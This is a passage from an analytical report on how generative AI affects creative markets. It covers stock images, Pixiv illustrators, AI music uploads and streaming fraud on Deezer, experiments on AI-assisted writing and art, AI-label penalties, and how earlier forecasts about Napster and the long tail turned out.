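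By this score, the average new image improved by about 1 percent and the average image sold by slightly less. Human-made images also improved a little, which suggests that the artists who stopped were mostly those whose pictures were least likely to sell. In a newer version that uses new measures, Goldberg estimates the improvement at 10 percent overall and 2 percent for human-made images. It is therefore fairly certain that quality rose, but the size of the increase depends on how pictures are scored. A score based on past sales also favours pictures that resemble those that sold well before.

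The finding on variety has changed more. In the 2025 paper, AI images differed more from older images under the same search term than new human-made images did, and the overall range of images widened. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few areas, which may limit their value, and human artists have moved into niches. These findings can both be true, since AI images may differ from older images but resemble one another. If the new images are nearly identical, however, buyers gain much less from having more of them.

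### Who left and who came

Many artists stopped uploading human-made images before AI images were allowed. In the six months between the announcement and the rule taking effect, the number of artists uploading human-made images fell by 16 percent, compared with 22 percent in the later period. These artists could not yet have lost many sales to AI. One complained on a forum that an AI artist could easily generate a hundred images, and asked how anyone could compete.

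Creators on Lofter, a Chinese art-sharing site, also became less active, according to a study summarized by the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026). The study found that they were reacting more to what the site's stance on AI signalled to them than to any particular tool. Popular creators and those who also posted elsewhere cut back most.

Some of the artists who left the stock site must have had a significant share of sales, because the market for human-made images became more concentrated. Goldberg and Lam calculated its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of how far a few sellers dominate a market. The index rose from about 1,400 to 1,900, roughly the change from seven equal sellers to five. However, the count of artists includes only people who uploaded a human-made image in a given month, so an artist who switched entirely to AI also appears to have left.

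The new artists uploaded more images each than the existing ones. AI increased output by about 160 percent under less popular search terms and by 85 percent under more popular ones. Goldberg and Lam warn that AI could almost completely take over the less popular terms. So far, however, human artists' output has fallen more under the popular terms, by 25 percent compared with 13 percent under the less popular ones.

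Output of human-made images also fell less under search terms that mostly return pictures of people, by 17 percent compared with 23 percent under other terms. The site requires a signed release for any human likeness, which is hard to get for an AI-generated face that may still resemble a real person. This legal requirement seems to have protected some photographers by making AI harder to use.

The study can't show how these changes affected artists' incomes, because it counts an image that sold once the same as one that sold 500 times. The site also sets a uniform price, so the results don't cover markets where competition would push prices down. The comparison with brand images assumes that AI didn't affect the supply of those images. If photographers who stopped photographing tennis balls also stopped photographing Starbucks, the true loss of human-made work is larger than the estimate.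 The data end about a year and a half after the announcement, and the software has improved a great deal since.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It was much less useful for comics because it could not draw a character consistently from panel to panel. The following month AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists before and after the release.

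Established illustrators posted 10.1 percent less than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Fewer than 0.5 percent of them had switched to posting mostly AI images. Newcomers made about 90 percent of the AI posts, and a typical AI newcomer posted 15 images a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the least active half increased theirs by 7 percent. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also think earlier studies, which found declines of 21 to 38 percent, overstated the effect because they looked only at prominent artists.

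Illustrators who linked to a shop or paid subscription posted 14.3 percent less, and other illustrators posted 9.4 percent less. Part of that gap arose because the first group was compared with comic artists who had something to sell, and those artists had been posting more than other comic artists.

Viewers' attention fell more sharply than output, with bookmarks per illustration dropping by about 30 percent relative to comics. Bookmarks fell most for fan art of the franchises that attracted the most AI images, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*. Uploads also fell more for these franchises, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid the tags that AI images used and to draw characters from more franchises, much as the stock photographers had moved into niches.

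This is the better of the two studies on established creators, because it follows the same people over time. It covers only six months after the release, and its data don't show whether an illustrator who stopped posting on Pixiv had stopped drawing or moved to another site.

### Commissioned work and the agencies

The results look quite different for artists who draw to order. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied China's leading platform for commissioning art after a leak made anime-style images much cheaper to produce. Average prices for these images fell by 64 percent relative to other genres, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. Established artists kept most of the market and gained the most.

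Those figures don't fit together as totals, because a 64 percent fall in prices and a 121 percent rise in orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. They are probably separate averages that give small and large sellers similar weight, so the rise in revenue calls for more caution than the other two figures. Still, clients who want a particular character in a particular pose need somebody to work with, and established artists can use AI to serve more clients.

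The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported on a survey of about 300 visual creators in Japan, including illustrators and designers, by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association. Of those surveyed, 22 percent said generative AI had cut their income in the past year, most often because companies had ordered less. The sample is small, and respondents can only guess why a client stopped hiring them.

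The stock agencies have found other ways to earn money. Getty Images stopped accepting AI pictures in September 2022, then launched its own generator a year later, trained on pictures it had the rights to use. Its rival Shutterstock earned about $104 million in 2023 by licensing its library to AI developers. The two announced a merger in January 2025. As with microstock, an agency can profit from a technology that reduces some of its suppliers' sales, because it owns or controls a much larger collection than any of them does.

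### How much AI music there is

Since January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used software that looks for the traces AI music generators leave in audio. Deezer claims the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer sells this software to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI music, but its figures are the longest series available.

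The January 2025 and April 2025 figures below come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and the January 2026 figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026). Deezer published the rest in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

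| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 10% | – |
| April 2025 | – | 18% | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

Uploads of other music have stayed roughly level, so AI accounts for nearly all of the growth, as it does among e-books. The latest count, from October, is still nearly 90,000 a day. Growth may have paused, as it did for Amazon's new titles in 2024, or it may be starting to plateau.

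Apple Music has disclosed that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads but less than 0.5 percent of listening (Alston 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). On Deezer, AI tracks get 1 to 3 percent of plays, but Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had arranged for machines to play the tracks. If 85 percent is typical, real people listening to AI music account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of Deezer's plays, close to Apple's figure.

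These shares don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why they get so few plays. Barmack (*Apple Music's Big AI Test*, 2026) reports that the platforms are betting the gap between uploads and listening may not last.

Data on people who switched from other services offer a partial check. The press release *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026) reports that 57 percent of the 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74 percent thought they had none. The 57 percent figure is compatible with AI music making up a very small share of listening. If each person had saved 500 songs at random and only one song in 600 was AI-generated, about 57 percent would have at least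 one.

### Royalty pools and fake plays

Most streaming services keep part of what subscribers pay and divide the rest according to each track's share of all plays. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that this makes them especially vulnerable to fake plays, which take money from real artists.

Suppose a streaming service has 100,000 subscribers who each pay €10 and play 1,000 songs a month. The service keeps 30 percent, which leaves €700,000 to divide among 100 million plays, or 0.7 cents per play. A musician with a million plays earns €7,000.

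Now a fraudster opens 1,000 paid accounts and uses software to play songs day and night, 10,000 times per account. The accounts cost €10,000, of which €7,000 goes into the pool. The pool is now €707,000 for 110 million plays, so each play earns about 0.64 cents. The fraudster collects about €64,000. The musician still has a million real plays but earns €6,430, a loss of 8 percent.

Generative AI makes streaming fraud harder to detect. Ten million fake plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a fraudster can cheaply generate 10,000 songs and play each 1,000 times, which looks like ordinary obscure music. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with using hundreds of thousands of AI songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties this way.

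Deezer removes the fraudulent plays it detects before dividing the royalty pool, and says human artists therefore lose very little. Whether that is true depends on how much fraud it misses, which outsiders cannot check.

Deezer's figures don't establish its further claim that fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading AI music, because they count plays rather than uploaders. A few fraudsters with large networks could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. AI music also accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the fraud on Deezer in 2025. About 8 percent of all plays that year were fraudulent, and fraudulent plays of AI tracks made up about 1 to 2.5 percent of all plays.

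### What the services have done

Deezer began labelling AI music for listeners in June 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by August, and that users will be able to hide AI music from search results before the end of 2026. Without recommendations, even a wonderful AI song would have little chance of being found within six months, so these rules largely shut AI music out of the random long tail, the unexpected hits that cheap production can bring.

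Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI use. It introduced optional declarations in March 2026 and made them compulsory in August for any work in which AI created a material portion. Apple plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label later in the year. The declarations cover songs made partly with AI, which Deezer's figures leave out, but fraudsters have an incentive not to declare AI use. Venable mentions another service that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, a total that includes spam made without AI.

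### From lawsuits to licences

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, the two best-known AI music generators, for training on their recordings without permission. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio and agreed to license music for a new subscription service. Warner settled with both firms the following month, while Universal and Sony continued their lawsuits against Suno. Suno had 25 million users, according to Kim and colleagues.

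Besides bringing in fees, the settlements restrict the AI music generators. Udio stopped letting users download their songs, and Suno agreed to limit downloads to paying customers and to replace its models with licensed ones. Someone who can't download a song can't easily upload it to Deezer, so these terms could reduce the number of AI songs reaching streaming services. The labels are using their copyrights to decide how AI music reaches an audience, which gives them back some of the gatekeeping power they lost when distribution became cheap. It is unclear how much of the settlement money will reach musicians.

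### AI songs on the charts

A few AI songs have reached specialist charts. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. About 3,000 sales were enough because so few people still buy downloads. In the same month a song by Xania Monet entered one of Billboard's R&B radio charts. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno for the music and voice.

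Billboard now uses Deezer's software to identify AI tracks on its charts. In Deezer's latest survey, 60 percent of streaming users said fully AI-generated tracks should not be on the main charts. If chart compilers exclude these tracks, the charts will stop being a good measure of how popular AI music is.

### Crowding out that the book data miss

Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors kept releasing human-written books at the same rate, whereas human artists on the stock site and Pixiv cut their output within months. This is probably in part because novels already under way keep appearing, while an illustrator can stop immediately. The studies' methods also matter. There can be losses even when total output holds steady, either because newcomers replace people who leave or because output would otherwise have grown. Only a comparison group reveals the second kind of loss, and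 the book studies have no comparison group as good as brand images or comics.

The stock site also shows that creators can leave in anticipation, before buyers can choose AI work. Sales data would record these departures as a fall in supply without showing the cause. If those who leave early include strong artists with good alternatives, as the rise in concentration suggests, the best work could get worse even as average quality improves.

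In music, human artists can lose income even if no listener prefers AI. A musician whose service misses the fake plays could lose 8 percent of her income, as in the example, while just as many people listen to her songs as before. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited has the same weakness because it pays authors from a shared fund according to pages read, but neither of the main book studies measures how that fund is divided.

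## Controlled experiments: how generative AI changes what creators make and what audiences prefer

The tape machines, digital cameras and e-book stores of earlier decades mostly changed how many works people released. Generative AI may also change how good those works are and how much they differ from one another. The earlier cases can't show these effects, because none of those tools wrote the story or drew the picture. Sales data can't isolate them either, since weaker authors seem more likely to use AI. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets AI, usually at random, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the AI.

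### Short stories

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone. A second could request one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and a third could request up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales without knowing which writers had received help.

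Writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than writers with none. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it seemed. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Most of the benefit went to people who had scored poorly on a short creativity test beforehand. With five ideas, raters thought these writers' stories were up to 26.6 percent better written, which brought them level with the most creative writers, whose scores hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas produced better stories than the most creative people could write alone.

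The stories with AI help were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose from about 90.0 to 90.8 with one AI idea. They report this rise as 10.7 percent of the range of scores among the unaided stories. The effect was statistically clear but not large.

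Later studies broadly agree. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity, so the average person with AI did better than about 61 percent of those without it. But their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

How much variety people lose depends on how they use the software. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that Doshi and Hauser's stories converged because every idea came from the same prompt. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invent plots in the voices of ten imaginary people with different backgrounds and tastes. Among the 97 stories in their experiment, those written with these ideas were no more alike than those written without them. The sample is small, but the estimate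 is precise enough to make an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) reports that stories converged on the same popular genres when AI did most of the creative work, but not when people contributed to the ideas and the outline.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let participants use GPT-5 mini however they liked, in one trial with 200 short stories and another with 400 product pitches. Half the participants could earn a bonus for being more original than the others, and half for technical quality. The AI's first drafts closely resembled one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". Participants then edited heavily, which made the final versions much more varied. Even so, AI-assisted work was significantly more alike than unaided work in 19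 of 28 comparisons.

The bonus for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures but slightly lowered their technical quality. The stories showed the same pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. This suggests that the market's rewards matter as much as the software. A novelist hoping for a bestseller has a reason to rewrite what the AI gives her, but someone uploading a hundred travel guides doesn't. Practice with AI may not make work more varied, because people with more experience of it copied more of its text.

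### Illustrations

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 219 professional and student artists in China in the summer of 2024. Each artist illustrated two passages from well-known novels, taking up to 150 minutes on each. Everyone drew the first illustration by hand. For the second, 168 artists could use Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney, while the other 51 again worked without AI. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. At least five experts scored each picture out of 100 without knowing how the artist had made it. They also scored snapshots of the work taken every 15 minutes.

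Artists using AI reached an average of 53 points in 15 minutes, while those working by hand needed an hour. After that, the AI users' pictures improved slowly, and among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, AI made no significant difference. Many artists stopped early. Access to the tool cut working time by an average of 24 minutes and raised final quality by only 0.15 standard deviations, a gain that could be due to chance. About a fifth of the artists with access didn't use the tool, so the gain for those who did was perhaps 0.19. Artists took most of the benefit as saved time, which in a market they could use to make more pictures.

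Chen, Gong and colleagues emphasize that 36 percent of the artists with access to AI produced a worse second picture, which they attribute to a loss of motivation. But an artist's two scores vary a lot even without AI, so about half of any group would do worse the second time by chance alone. The share of poor pictures fell and the share of very good ones rose, which is hard to describe as a "mediocrity trap". The participants were young, with an average age of 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full time in art or design.

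The study is less informative about variety. Chen, Gong and colleagues conclude that diversity survived because similarity did not decline with AI, but they would need to show that similarity didn't rise. They also compared the pictures using one-sentence captions written by a computer. Two pictures of the same scene would get nearly the same caption whether they shared a glossy style or had completely different styles.

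In the same data, artists' first scores predicted their second scores less well among those who used AI. The correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.43 among artists who worked without AI both times. If AI weakens that link in real markets too, hits will become harder to forecast, which would enlarge the random long tail.

### Blind comparisons of fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with much stronger writers. They paid 28 students and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then read unlabelled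 pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose between them.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports that the writers chose the human work 82.7 percent of the time. General readers, asked which passage was better written, chose the AI passage between 50 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it further training on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The writers now judged the AI passage better written 58 percent of the time, and general readers did so 70 percent of the time. The study's headline figure for general readers, an odds ratio of 5.42, corresponds to choosing AI in seven comparisons out of ten, not to a preference of more than five to one.

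This test favoured the software in one respect, because the model had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 passages and whatever they remembered. The writers were also imitating someone else on assignment, which is not how novelists usually work. Still, the result is striking for a model from 2024. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not cover the work of turning raw text into a coherent novel.

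General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Their agreement on the fine-tuned comparisons was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the writers, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Such varied tastes fit the logit model's assumption that any work might be somebody's favourite.

Fine-tuning also made AI text harder to detect. Pangram, the detector used in the main studies of Amazon's e-books, flagged 97 percent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Those studies would therefore miss most books written with fine-tuned models.

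In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) points out that the passages were short and didn't need to stay coherent over many pages, which probably helped the AI.

### Telling the difference

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers to say which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The AI pictures were probably much better than average because people who make AI art had submitted them, and the blog's readers are not a cross-section of the public.

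Participants also named a favourite picture, and they were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. The pictures were unlabelled, and those with the lowest opinion of AI art still chose an AI picture 47 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 52 percent expected from choosing at random. Those with the highest opinion chose one 60 percent of the time.

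Listeners also have trouble identifying AI music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), people heard one AI song and one song by an independent artist and had to say which was AI. When the songs were paired at random, listeners did no better than guessing. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites a study that Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos announced in November 2025 with the claim that AI "fools 97% of music fans". Figures like this depend heavily on the test. If passing requires classifying three songs correctly, someone who guesses will fail seven times in eight.

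If listeners can't tell AI tracks from human-made ones, sound quality is unlikely to be the main reason AI tracks get so few plays on Deezer, which doesn't recommend them.

### What an AI label does

To measure the effect of a label, researchers show everyone the same work but tell only some of them that AI made it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of experiments on creative writing, 16 in all, with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, using samples all written by ChatGPT. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, ratings were 6.2 percent lower on average when readers believed that AI was involved. Presenting the AI as more human or describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce this penalty.

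The penalty is small enough that single experiments often fail to detect it. In one experiment with 2,755 people, described in the research's *Online Appendix*, the label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about humans.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested 254 people with two short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, and found no reliable penalty for the AI label. The stories averaged 4.52 out of 7 when labeled as AI-written and 4.72 when labeled as human-written, a gap of about 4 percent. That is close to the average from the larger set, so the study was probably too small to confirm it. The label had a much bigger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story, with average guesses of 148 minutes for the supposed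 human and 6 minutes for the AI. Readers who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found a larger effect. They compared passages by the French author Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4 and swapped some of the labels. Their 556 participants showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text was labelled as human. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* found that listeners liked classical pieces less when they believed AI had composed them, but did not consistently do so for electronic music.

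Since Amazon doesn't show buyers which books contain AI text, the penalty currently affects few book sales.

### More good works, but perhaps fewer great ones

In the worked example of 1,000 works, quality had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose instead that AI raises the mean to 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.8.

| | Before AI | With AI, same output | With AI, triple output |
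|---|---|---|---|
| Works released | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Average quality | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.47 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| Works above 2.33 | 10 | 6 | 17 |

If output stays the same, the typical work improves but the number of outstanding works falls from ten to six. Output would have to grow by about 77 percent to restore the original number. If output triples, there are more outstanding works than before, even though quality varies less.

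The experiments don't show that the spread narrows in this way. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the weaker writers caught up while the strongest stayed the same, which would leave the top ten unchanged. In the illustration study, the share of very good pictures rose. But we can't learn much about real hits from either study, because the best 1 percent of 293 stories is only three.

Similarity is a separate problem, since stories with similar plots can still differ in quality. It reduces the number of hits mainly because near-copies compete for the same readers. If 3,000 novels came in sets of ten near-copies, readers would be choosing from 300 distinct books, fewer than the 1,000 they had before. The increase in similarity that Doshi and Hauser measured is far smaller. But *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which reviews other studies, reports that AI stories tend to explain their themes too much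 and favour tidy plots with a single thread. If so, a large number of them would produce fewer surprises than the same number of human stories.

### From ratings to sales

General readers in laboratory tests often preferred AI writing, but AI books on Amazon attract far fewer readers than other books. One reason is that the researchers used AI unusually well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gave the models detailed descriptions of each author's style, while many people who upload AI books to Amazon are newcomers who may make little effort.

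Average ratings are also a poor guide to sales. A novel that every reader rates 6 out of 9 has the same average as one that half rate 9 and half rate 3. But the second will probably sell better, because readers have thousands of alternatives and buy the few they expect to love. The experiments leave out how readers find books, too. Participants read whatever the researchers give them, while a buyer first has to come across the book, often because of its author's name or a friend's recommendation.

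Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon point out that their readers didn't know which passages were AI-generated, so the preference might shrink if AI books were labelled. But they add that AI books may be so much cheaper to produce that some people would buy them anyway. None of these experiments asked people to spend their own money.

The results are also becoming dated, because most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may compare better with professional writers. Readers' attitudes could change too, and Berg and his colleagues leave open whether the label penalty will fade, persist or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

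## How earlier forecasts from cheap production turned out

Most predictions about generative AI and culture rest on analogies, and researchers have measured how accurate forecasts based on analogies are. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts how eight real conflicts would end, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. Experts who worked through analogies step by step picked the right outcome 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who relied on unaided judgement, which was barely better than guessing.

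The method has five steps. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits the experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator, not the expert, then applies a fixed rule and forecasts the outcome matched to the highest-rated case. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), the working paper behind the article, gives an example from the takeover bid. One expert listed a bank takeover, rated 8, and two mergers, rated 4 and 3. The bank had sold for about the price first offered, so the forecast was that the target company would too.

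| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert recalled one case | 53 | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more cases | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

People who can recall several relevant cases may simply know more, so the table doesn't prove that adding cases improves a forecast. The similarity of the cases seems to matter more than how many there are. When Green and Armstrong counted every case as a vote instead of using only the closest, accuracy fell to about 40 percent. Experts also did badly when they predicted something that their own analogies did not support. In 22 such forecasts, they were right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

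Later results are weaker. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to forecast the take-up of two government schemes, one subsidizing laptops for students. Analogies improved accuracy by only 8.4 percent, perhaps because the experts made the final forecasts themselves and recalled about one case each. All these tests concern disputes and public projects that end within months or a few years. A market for novels may be harder to forecast because it has no fixed list of outcomes and keeps changing for decades.

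Green and Armstrong suspect that people who use analogies without a procedure stop looking once they find one that supports their view. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, because it thought Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been open long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

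### New music after Napster

In July 2000, about a year after Napster appeared, the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on music downloading. Lars Ulrich, the drummer of Metallica, which was suing Napster, said that if people could download music free, the industry would not be viable, its jobs would be lost and "the diverse voices of the artists will disappear" (*Music on the Internet*, 2001). The committee's chairman, Orrin Hatch, warned more cautiously that misuse of the technology could destroy the incentive to create and publish. Napster's chief executive, Hank Barry, said that Napster was helping the industry and that its users bought more records, according to Pollstar's *Mr. Ulrich Goes To Washington*.

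Barry's forecast did badly, since American record revenue fell steeply after 1999, largely because of copying. Ulrich correctly predicted the loss of revenue, but music did not decline as he expected. The number of new songs tripled between 2000 and 2010, and none of Waldfogel's measures shows a fall in quality.

Ulrich went wrong by assuming that music would stay as expensive to make as it was for his band. He told the senators that Metallica spent many months and many hundreds of thousands of dollars on an album. A band with those costs needs large sales, but a band that spends $10,000 needs far fewer, and one that records at home for pleasure needs none. He was closer to the truth about jobs. He listed the producers, engineers and studio owners whom Metallica paid, and census figures that Waldfogel reports show that employment in sound recording fell by 24 percent between 2002 and 2017.

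A weaker version of Ulrich's forecast may still be true. Linda Gorman points out in NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012) that nobody can know how much music people would have made if costs had fallen without piracy. They could have made even more new music, or better music, if it had paid better.

At the same hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy compared Napster to videotape, which the film industry had once wanted Congress to block and had gone on to make money from. He concluded that "things tend to get sorted out". If he had listed the differences as well as the similarities, he might have noticed that people paid for videotapes but not for music on Napster. His analogy therefore only worked if someone found a way to charge for music online.

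In the AEA interview *Are we in a "golden age" for entertainment?* (2017), Waldfogel names 2016 as the year when streaming growth finally more than made up for falling sales. He explains that someone who values a song at 50 cents won't buy it for $1, so the label earns nothing from that person. But 20 such songs a month are worth $10 to the same person, who may then pay $10 for a subscription. Leahy was roughly right about where the labels would end up, but the recovery came too late to help a studio that closed in 2009.

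### Hits and niches

In October 2004 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, published an article called "The Long Tail", which he later expanded into a book. He argued that shops had room only for what sold well, while an online store could offer everything. He predicted that demand for obscure works would add up and that the market would shift from hits to niches. He reported that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, about as many as a large bookshop carried. He later cut his estimate of that share to roughly a quarter.

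Harvard Business School professor Anita Elberse tested the long-tail forecast in a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Should You Invest in the Long Tail?" On Rhapsody, a subscription service with more than a million tracks, the top 10 percent of tracks got 78 percent of plays and the top 1 percent got 32 percent. Of the 3.9 million digital tracks that sold at least one copy in 2007, 91 percent sold fewer than 100. At an Australian DVD rental service, obscure films attracted mostly heavy users, who also rented the hits, and customers rated the obscure films lower. Elberse advised companies to keep investing in likely hits.

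Anderson replied that she had defined the tail by percentages, whereas he meant anything a shop would not stock. Ten percent of a million tracks is 100,000, more than most record shops carried, so by his definition about a fifth of Rhapsody's plays came from the tail. The share was smaller when people paid by the song. Among the American downloads of 2011 that Aguiar and Waldfogel studied, tracks outside the top 100,000 made up under 5 percent of sales. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar song at no extra cost, which probably explains much of the difference.

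Streaming has since made the long tail much longer without greatly increasing its share of listening. In 2023, 158 million tracks, or 86 percent of the catalogue, had fewer than 1,000 plays each. Of these, 46 million had none, so the other 112 million had at most 112 billion plays between them. That was less than 3 percent of the roughly 4 trillion plays worldwide that year.

Listening has spread out in other ways, however. Most plays now go to music more than eighteen months old, which shops often had no room for, although much of it is old hits. Country and Latin music are also gaining on R&B and hip-hop, whose share of album consumption fell from 41 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in the first half of 2026, Sherman (2026) reports in *Latin and country surge in the US*. These shares come from the chart of the 200 most popular albums, so they show one kind of hit replacing another but can't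 show what happened to niches.

Anderson was right that people would want works that shops did not stock, but mostly wrong that the market would move away from hits. Elberse's evidence fits later sales better, but album sales became less concentrated in the following years, so hits did not gain market share everywhere. Participants in the debate also paid little attention to newcomers with hits of their own. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums nearly tripled in the 2000s, a change that would not show up in a count of niche sales or a measure of concentration.

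### Labels and publishers

Hatch also told the 2000 hearing that musicians could become "self-publishers dealing directly with their fans". Roger McGuinn of the Byrds told the senators that he had made about 15 albums with the group and never received royalties beyond modest advances. Many musicians and authors now publish directly, but the prediction that they would bypass the big firms came true only in part. Major and large independent labels still backed more than nine in ten charting tracks in the early 2020s, and the large publishers kept most of their revenue. Waldfogel said in 2017 that big firms could leave the risk-taking to smaller ones and invest in what was more likely to sell. He thought traditional publishers would have turned down *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, but Random House bought it once it was popular.

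### Who lost, and when

Each of these forecasts was fairly accurate about the immediate effect but wrong about what followed. Copying did cut revenue, online shops did sell obscure works, and anyone could publish. The mistakes came from assuming that other things would stay the same, such as the cost of making a record or how a large firm behaves when it loses control of distribution.

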